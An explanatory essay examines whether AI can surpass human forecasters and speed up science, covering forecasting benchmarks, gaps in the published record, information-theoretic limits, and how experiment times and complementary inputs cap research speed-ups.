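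Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions from databases of things like share prices and conflict deaths, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute considers these a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on them.

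In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison. The superforecasters had answered a single set of questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. The AI systems kept improving and answered other questions later, so the institute had to estimate the relative difficulty of the two sets. Good Judgment argued that a fair test would have included teams of forecasters, which had beaten individuals in randomised trials. It also complained that some of the supposedly hard questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, needed only a database.

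The company has a commercial interest, but its point about the old baseline is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute had warned that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The objection about teamwork is weaker than it seems, because the institute compares each system with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. This favours the humans, although Cassi's system also combines several forecasts.

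The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from it seem to have appeared by early December.

### Beating the price

Good Judgment also raised a more serious problem. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for many of its questions, so a system could score well by copying it. In a prediction market, a contract that pays £1 if an event happens might trade at 36p, which amounts to a collective estimate of about 36%. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

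In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested whether 527 entrants improved on the prices they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, two did, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, but luck alone would have produced about two. Luck is a less convincing explanation for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. Their individual p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, and they may well have a real but small edge.

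On the market questions alone, a forecaster who submitted the market price would have scored 70.9 on the index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. ForecastBench also runs some ordinary language models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

The same data show on a small scale that irreducible error depends on the information available. The prices in the questions were ten days old by the time forecasts were due. Across 3,175 questions, the older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for prices on the due date, so ten days of news removed 9% of the error. That is a fairly large gain compared with what most of the AI systems achieved using the old price.

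The Financial Times ran a separate test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did as well as the market but no better, and judging by its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters had beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The difference in accuracy was small, since a 93% forecast of an event that happens scores only about 0.005 worse on the Brier score than a 100% forecast.

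Studies disagree about whether AI forecasts add information beyond the market price. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that models added close to nothing across 25 ForecastBench rounds, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, reports that a specialised system from the investment firm Bridgewater did add information. The system alone was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but its forecast combined with the market price was more accurate than the price alone. Specialised systems do much more research than a single model answering a prompt, which may explain the difference.

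Traders have made much larger claims. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting one company founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them. If the claims are true, some market prices are much less accurate than they could be. But traders with the best results are also more likely to talk about them at a conference than traders who lost money.

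### FutureEval's direct contest

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as the AI bots in the same period. They have three days for each question and can discuss it, and their forecasts are hidden from the bots. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots using separate questions, so that luck on the shared ones doesn't affect which bots it picks.

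The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$100\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave 60% to the actual outcome and the bots gave 49%, the bots would score about −20. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) together give the record so far.

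| Season | Bots' average score | Shortfall in probability given to the actual outcome | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The bots showed no clear progress against the professionals for four seasons, then closed nearly the whole gap before the next contest. The summer deficit has a p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence that either team was better. In July, Good Judgment supported its case by noting that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", but the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, made that out of date.

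The best individual people still outscore the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining more bots doesn't necessarily help. The summer team of ten bots was almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

FutureEval isn't an exact test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Its questions mix politics with company results, petrol prices and sport, and they all resolve within months. The spring bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small. An AI could match the professionals overall by forecasting petrol prices well, while still doing worse than them on elections.

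### A plateau or a crossing point?

If people were already near the limit, AI scores should rise to the human level and stay there, whereas if the limit is far away, the scores should pass that level and keep rising. Both possibilities fit the 2026 results, and the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is much too small to show which is right.

Other causes could also produce an apparent plateau. Two forecasters who start from the same market price will tend to get similar scores, whatever their ability. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that the best human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a skilled person may still match AI partly because they are using it. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed people "simple automated tools", but a frontier AI model is hardly a simple tool.

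The spring contest offers one hint that the limit had not been reached. Two forecasters at the limit who have the same information must give the same probabilities, because each question has only one best answer. The teams gave different probabilities. The published margin of error implies that the differences between their scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so one team often gave the actual outcome a probability about a fifth higher than the other did. Unless the teams had very different information, at least one was making avoidable mistakes.

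Averaging can therefore also reduce the error. For any two forecasts p and q, the squared error of their average is the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of (p − q)². If two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their answers improves the Brier score by 0.01. It must therefore be possible to forecast more accurately than either of them, though perhaps not by much.

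de Neufville thinks there is more. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now considers them close. Some of their remaining faults are mundane, such as failing to read certain web pages, which suggests that they are not near their ceiling. Speed has also turned out to be useful. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and can base each step on historical frequencies where a person would rely on intuition. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in few tasks besides games.

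A decisive test would give new AI systems and human teams the same geopolitical questions at the same time, with the same information and no market price, and repeat this as the systems improve. If AI's lead kept growing, people could not have been near the limit. A shared plateau would become the better explanation if successive generations of AI stayed level with people, including people who had no AI help. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring contest, which had 99 questions, the test would need about 1,300 questions to have even a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of one point.

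Nobody could directly measure the irreducible error in forecasting a real election, because the election happens only once. In *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, researchers can reload the same position and play it forward many times. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using the game to test how well AI predicts the effects of changing one thing. Repeated play also reveals the true probability of each outcome, so it could show how far a forecaster is from perfect. The game is much simpler than world politics, so its results would only partly apply to real events.

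Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to those that decision-makers care about most. Someone choosing a policy wants to know what would happen if they adopted it. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on plain ones when the institute tested it about a year ago, and Alexander reports that experts still think it trails superforecasters on them. Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's example is from the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

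Even if accuracy plateaued, AI could still make forecasts more cheaply and in greater numbers than people can. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team's work on one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. With some extra computing, an AI can make a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions. So even if people are already as accurate as anyone can be about the next election, an organisation with such a system could plan for far more of what might follow it.

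## How much of the knowledge AI would need is missing from the record?

The irreducible error in a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows, so new facts can help where more intelligence can't. The second limit Dasey describes is that many useful facts are missing from anything a machine could read. They are missing for several reasons, and greater intelligence could help much more with some of these than with others.

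### Four gaps in the record

Researchers have measured the gap left by unpublished failures more thoroughly than any other. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so anyone can compare the registered trials with the published ones. For 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that 38 of 74 registered trials found a clear benefit, and that journals published all but one of those. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* counts 23 unpublished trials, so 22 of the 36 less favourable trials never appeared. Successes made up 73% of the published trials but 51% of all registered trials. Some articles also reported their analyses selectively. Depending on the drug, the effect in the FDA's data was 10% to 41% smaller than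 in the journals.

The missing antidepressant trial results were in the FDA's files all along, but someone reasoning from the journals alone would have had little evidence that they existed. Statisticians often look for missing trials by checking whether small studies show larger benefits than big ones, because small studies with dull results are the easiest to leave unpublished. Plots of the published antidepressant trials showed no such pattern.

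Many failures are missing from the record. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from one set of publicly funded experiments. In another study Lee cites, 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. AI research has the same problem. In a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, mostly by using weak versions of those methods for comparison. There is some evidence that failures would be useful to AI. One language model predicted chemical reactions better once its training included reactions that hadn't worked. Lee's broader idea is that a record full of failures would make AI a better judge of research,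 but this is untested.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found no team that had succeeded using published articles alone, and every successful team had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Certain electrical leads, for example, had to be very short, and even people who had built a working laser might not know at first that the length mattered.

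Sometimes the record contains plenty of data on a question but still can't settle it. In the 1990s, large studies of women who had chosen to take hormones after menopause suggested that the treatment cut their risk of heart disease by roughly 40%. The hormones may have protected the heart, or healthier women may have been more likely to take them. In 2002, a trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 American women to hormones or a placebo found about 29% more heart disease in the hormone group. Better analysis later removed much of the contradiction. In 2008, researchers reanalysed one of the older studies as though it had been a trial and got results close to the real trial's, though they already knew what answer to expect.

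Other facts are missing because nobody has observed them yet. Lee also reports that more than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail to win approval. Companies have usually studied these drugs in cells and animals first, so the failure rate shows roughly how little researchers can predict from existing knowledge about what a drug will do in people. A better judge of the evidence would presumably have dropped some of the failures sooner, but would still have lacked the results of trials that hadn't happened.

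### Why thinking cannot create data

Information theory gives an exact version of this problem. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the data that someone has about it, and Z whatever they conclude from the data. If their only contact with X is through Y, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This formula, the data-processing inequality, means that a conclusion can't contain more information about the world than the data behind it.

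Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden it under a cup, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says it landed heads. You would need one bit of information to be certain how it landed, and the witness's report supplies about 0.53 bits. However long you think about the report, you can't be right more than 90% of the time. A second witness would help by adding new data.

More data can also be expensive. If a coin lands heads with probability p, and someone estimates p by flipping the coin n times, their typical error is

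$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

After 100 flips of a fair coin, the standard error of the estimated probability of heads is 0.05. A superintelligence that saw the same flips and knew nothing else about the coin would face much the same uncertainty. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 flips, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data. Someone who knows that mints make nearly fair coins needs fewer flips, but that knowledge came from earlier observations.

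### Benthall's argument

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that the need for data makes an intelligence explosion unlikely. The argument starts from a formula of Bostrom's for the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, improves:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

O is "optimisation power", the effort put into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. In the earlier growth equation, r falls from 1 to 0.

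Benthall then looked for reasons why resistance would grow. Becoming more intelligent about anything partly means predicting it better, and an ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. A predictor could calculate the rule more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better P(H), its belief before seeing any data, but by definition it would have no evidence to guide that change. That leaves better data, which have no obvious upper limit. The system has to interact with the world to get them, so a machine that only rewrote its own code would eventually stop improving.

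Benthall called this "not a decisive argument", and it has some major weaknesses. The limits on accuracy and speed show that a ceiling exists, but not that AI is near it. A few hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no real system comes close to applying Bayes' rule exactly to everything it knows, and better approximations could keep helping for a long time. Developers also improve a system's starting assumptions by testing which designs learn best from old data. In Benthall's model this counts as using data, but it requires no new data.

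Much of the argument also depends on what "autonomously" means. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue more recently against self-improvement in isolation in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output will, if the training works perfectly, be the same as its predecessor. But they point out that a machine can work without people and still read instruments, query databases and run experiments. Benthall admitted that nobody can say how hard data are to get without describing the system's surroundings. For a machine with access to a laboratory, the need for data therefore limits how fast it can improve, and that limit depends on how long the experiments take.

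### What computation can add

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat Stockfish, learned chess from the rules and games against itself, without any human games. This looks like a counterexample to the data-processing inequality, because the rules fit on a page but the trained network contained a lot of strategy that no human had taught it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to standard information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would already know the best move in every position from the rules of chess alone, so playing millions of games would teach it nothing. Any real player has to work out what the rules imply, and doing so produces knowledge they can use.

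They tested this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A simple rule updated every cell according to its own state and its two neighbours', and 48 updates turned a random starting row into a final one. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under one rule there was little to learn, and the models learned it quickly. Under another they made no progress, because they could find no pattern in the results, which looked random. Under a third they kept improving as training went on, because the rows contained complicated patterns they could learn gradually. All of the data came from tiny, almost identical programs, so computation alone can sometimes produce a lot of learnable material.

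This considerably weakens the missing-data argument in formal domains, because a mathematician who has the axioms can in principle work out what follows from them. But in medicine, nobody has a complete set of rules for how a liver works, or a full description of the state of any patient's liver. Finzi and colleagues note that if a computer could simulate natural processes accurately enough, simulated data could replace all real data. However, people would have to compare the simulation with measurements to know whether it was that accurate.

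### What the existing record still holds

An episode in October 2026 suggests that readers have not yet extracted most of what the record contains, which leaves more for a more intelligent reader to find. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a "seed" for each curve, a long number that fixes part of it, without saying where the seeds came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had generated them by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

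Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude, without mentioning the joke, and had an answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting point from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* how he independently rewrote the procedure and confirmed the result. For example, starting the generator at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 produces the seed of the curve P-256 on the 1,842nd try.

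This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so picking out one of them takes only 26 bits, and each published seed is 160 bits long. For 26 years, the standard had contained enough information to find the answer, while the remembered story misled searchers. A correct guess also reproduces the seeds exactly, so searchers could be sure when they had found it. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the NSA left out. More intelligence won't recover the reason if it left no trace.

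Useful knowledge can also be scattered across papers that nobody has read together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial later found that it did for some patients. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, far more than people could compare, so AI might find many more of these connections. They would be promising hypotheses, but someone would still have to test them, as with the fish oil.

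### Learning practical skills

Practical skill seems harder to recover from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted hands-on biology tasks over eight weeks, half with only the internet and half with leading AI models as well. Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, and AI made no statistically significant difference to how many did, though people with AI tended to get further through the steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as we would expect if some skills are easier to show than to describe.

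The trial is only weak evidence that tacit knowledge sets a lasting limit. It had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models also gave participants wrong technical details, which was a failure to use written knowledge. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind the best current models.

### Recording more of the world

Measuring more can fill some gaps. AI weather models do well partly because instruments had already recorded 40 years of the atmosphere. A camera in one of Collins's laboratories would have captured the length of the leads even if the builder never thought to mention it, along with thousands of irrelevant details. To find out that the length of the leads mattered, someone would have to compare lasers that worked with lasers that didn't, so the camera would need to have recorded the failures too.

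Records of expert work can also mislead a machine. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health-records company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This meant it had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions, and that signal can't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis.

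AI can learn from its own results once it is in use, though this can be slow. Self-driving cars improved much as AlphaZero did. Better software let them drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how quickly the cars' use could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries, and sometimes individual organisations, to need their own such loop, because much of their knowledge is unwritten and privacy concerns limit what they will share.

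Newer systems may make these loops easier to run. The system in *Recursa* (2026) revises its own store of instructions, skills and memories after working on tasks, without a stronger model to write the revisions. It then did better on tasks it hadn't seen. If it worked as well inside a company, it could pick up some of that company's unwritten habits without sending private data elsewhere, though other companies would learn nothing from it. So far the underlying language model stays the same, and bad data can spread errors through the store.

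Learning on the job also teaches a system mostly about what people already do. Hospital records, for example, can't show how patients would have responded to a drug nobody has given them.

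## How fast can experiments supply the missing knowledge?

To learn how patients respond to a new drug, researchers have to give it to them and wait. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments and learn more from the results. But if it couldn't also shorten the wait, experiments would limit how fast any progress that depends on them could happen.

### A two-year wait

Breast screening offers a recent example. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that enrolled women from 12 April 2021 to 7 December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two.

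The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. The researchers had to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Sweden invites most women every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The two-year period for the last woman who joined ended in December 2024, and the results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. Faster analysis might have saved some of the final year, but the researchers would still have had to wait for the cancers to appear.

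Some answers came sooner. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* reports that the analysis, published in 2023, also showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to cause trouble.

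Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI was unlikely to be much worse than a second radiologist, but not whether it prevents interval cancers. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction, a trial would need about 1.2 million women. Enrolling that many would make the result more precise, but it would still take two years to get.

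### Luuk's search model

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of this kind of delay as part of an argument about how an AI could cause a catastrophe. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, imagines a researcher with a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test is productive is then

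$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

Each test takes the same time whoever chooses it, so intelligence helps only by wasting fewer tests. A researcher with high skill progresses faster than one with low skill by a factor of

$$M = \frac{\beta_{high} + (1-\beta_{high})r}{\beta_{low} + (1-\beta_{low})r}$$

Suppose a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. A researcher with a skill of 0.9 makes a productive choice 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses were productive, the first would be only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing would often work. This ratio grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

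Luuk also simulated longer searches, in which some hypotheses become testable only after the researcher has confirmed others. Each test took one unit of time in a digital version and 100 in a physical version. A perfect chooser, with a skill of 1, needed 9.4 units on average in the digital version and 902 in the physical one. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long. But in both versions, even a perfect chooser needed about nine tests, one after another.

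Intelligence was no less valuable when tests were slow. In the physical version, the pace of the experiments limited both researchers, but the one with a skill of 0.9 finished in 979 time units and the one with 0.1 in 8,753, so the more intelligent researcher was still 8.9 times as fast.

The limit of nine depends on the skill Luuk gives the ordinary researcher. With a skill of 0.009, the limit would be 100, and the simulated advantage in the physical version was 55. The right number for real scientists is hard to know, but drug trials give a rough idea. More than 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail to win approval, so someone who chose only drugs that would succeed could get at least ten times as many approvals from the same number of trials, though each trial would still take years.

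Luuk's model also leaves out much of what a more intelligent scientist might do. The most intelligent researcher possible in the model picks perfectly from a fixed list of hypotheses, but never thinks of a new one or uses the result of one test to judge a different hypothesis. Luuk describes the fixed time per test as the model's strongest assumption. Luuk defends it by arguing that any faster method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to check with slow tests first, but accepts that later tests could then be much faster and that the simulation doesn't include this.

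That omission could matter a lot. Suppose a drug trial takes ten years, and during the first one researchers find a blood test that gives the same answer after one year. Five trials in a row would then take 14 years instead of 50, because the first would still take ten years but the other four would take one year each.

### Intelligence and its complements

Economists call laboratory time a complement to intelligence if research needs both and one can't easily replace the other. They often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula. Let L be the amount of laboratory work, I the amount of intelligence and Y the rate of discovery. With equal weights,

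$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/I}$$

If L and I both start at 1, so does discovery, Y. Increasing intelligence tenfold while laboratory work stays the same raises Y to 1.82. Infinite intelligence would remove the term 1/I but raise Y only to 2. The table shows how much these gains depend on the elasticity, with laboratory work held at its starting level.

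| Elasticity | Discovery with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No cap |

Only an elasticity below 1 creates a cap, so a sceptic needs to show that the elasticity is below 1 and will stay there.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply the formula to the whole economy. They divide production into physical work and work that people can do remotely, and argue that the two are complements. Kording's shorter account, *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of a baseball player. However good the player's brain becomes at predicting the ball, their arms can move only so fast. For medicine, Kording's example of a slow-growing input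 is trials on people.

Kording and Marinescu's main calculation uses an elasticity of 0.6, which comes from studies of how easily equipment replaces workers in American manufacturing. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the number they need. They also point out that computers became vastly cheaper, yet information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, which is consistent with an elasticity below 1. But early computers could do only a few of the things that people do by thinking, so this history is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of them.

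The cap also requires the physical input to stay roughly fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by comparing prices. The cost of a given AI task has been halving about every six months, whereas the price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. One reader of Kording's article replied that poor software may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case smarter AI would improve them almost as fast as it improved itself. In the formula, doubling both L and I doubles Y at any elasticity, so the cap would keep rising if intelligence could keep increasing the amount of laboratory work.

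### The tasks that remain

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research itself. He is not the Charles Jones whose model of research appeared earlier. He divides research into many tasks and asks what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some of them. He takes the elasticity from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which put it at about 0.5 in the typical field. As Jones notes, that study concerns how the abilities of different people combine, so it is only indirect evidence about how thinking combines with laboratory work.

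At an elasticity of 0.5, his results for infinitely productive AI follow a simple rule:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

Here s is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI does not improve. If s is one half, research becomes four times as fast. Its speed doubles because the half of the tasks that AI improves no longer slows research down, as in the table, and doubles again because all the money can now go to the tasks AI does not improve.

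Jones starts from an estimate that about a third of research spending goes on machines, materials and buildings, and the rest on people. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would speed up only 2.25 times. If AI could improve only half of that third, because the other half consisted of things like telescopes and electricity, research would speed up 1.44 times.

Taking over people's work has a much larger effect. If AI also did 90% of what human researchers do, and every machine were infinitely productive, research could become 225 times as fast. But if, as before, half the spending on machines, materials and buildings goes on things AI can't improve, the same rule gives research that is only about 18 times as fast. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them. In mathematics or software design, almost every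 task is a form of thinking, so s could become tiny. In drug development or particle physics, experiments would keep it much larger.

In AI research, the complement is computing power. In every field, though, the rule depends on money being able to buy more of whatever is limiting research. A cancer trial with more money could open more clinics and enrol more women, but it couldn't shorten the two-year wait.

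### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He calls this benefit the marginal return to intelligence. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more thinking, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

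Amodei lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at their own pace and many experiments must be done in sequence. The second is a lack of data. For instance, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, which includes chaos. The fourth is people, whose laws, habits and rights restrict what anyone can do. The fifth is the laws of physics, such as the speed of light.

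In Amodei's account, the laws of physics are the only absolute limit. Over time, intelligence could find ways around some of the other limits, for example by designing a bigger accelerator or a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment. Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. He thinks 100 years of progress in a single year is much less likely, because some experiments take a fixed time and scientists have to repeat the cycle of experiment and redesign at least a few times.

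The best evidence for this estimate is that scientists have often had good ideas later than they could have. Amodei reckons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One such tool, the gene-editing method CRISPR, uses part of a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. If a shortage of ideas caused that delay, more intelligence might have removed much of it.

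Hindsight makes such cases look easier than they were. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many odd features of bacteria, and most of them never led to anything like CRISPR. The tenfold figure is also a guess, as Amodei says, and his company sells AI. A reader on LessWrong thought the essay too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be confident of that, but it doesn't follow that a way exists. It makes more sense to look at what each proposed shortcut would save.

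### Running tests side by side

The Swedish trial already tested women in parallel on an enormous scale. Following them one at a time, for two years each, would have taken about 212,000 years. The researchers followed them together and finished in less than four years, but adding more women could never have brought the time below two years.

Luuk argues that running experiments in parallel produces more results but doesn't make any one of them arrive sooner. This matters most when each experiment depends on the last. With enough equipment, a thousand independent week-long experiments could all finish in a week, but a chain of 50 week-long experiments would seem to need 50 weeks, however many laboratories were available.

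Intelligence can shorten even a chain, though, because a researcher who can guess a result doesn't have to wait for it. Suppose that someone predicts each result correctly with probability p and starts a long chain of experiments all at once, designing each as though the earlier predictions were right. The work is useful up to and including the first surprise. On average, each waiting period then produces

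$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

useful results. A researcher who is right half the time gets two, and one who is right 90% of the time gets ten. Luuk's simulated researchers test one hypothesis at a time, so none of them can gain speed in this way.

This trick has limits. Some experiments physically need what the previous one produced, such as a purified protein or a mouse that has reached old age. The irreducible error in predicting results also limits p. Researchers learn least from the results they can predict, so the trick works better for routine checks than for discoveries.

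Parallel testing also can't replace choosing well what to test when the number of possibilities is huge. Luuk cites an estimate that about 10³³ molecules might be useful as drugs. A laboratory that had tested a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than a millionth of them.

### Learning more from each experiment

An experiment in Luuk's model gives a yes or no answer about one hypothesis. Real experiments can rule out many hypotheses at once. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them separately could take 999 tests. Instead, a chemist could number the compounds from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that killed the bacterium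 would show which digits of the right compound's number are 1. As long as the compounds didn't interfere with one another, ten tests run at the same time would be enough to identify it.

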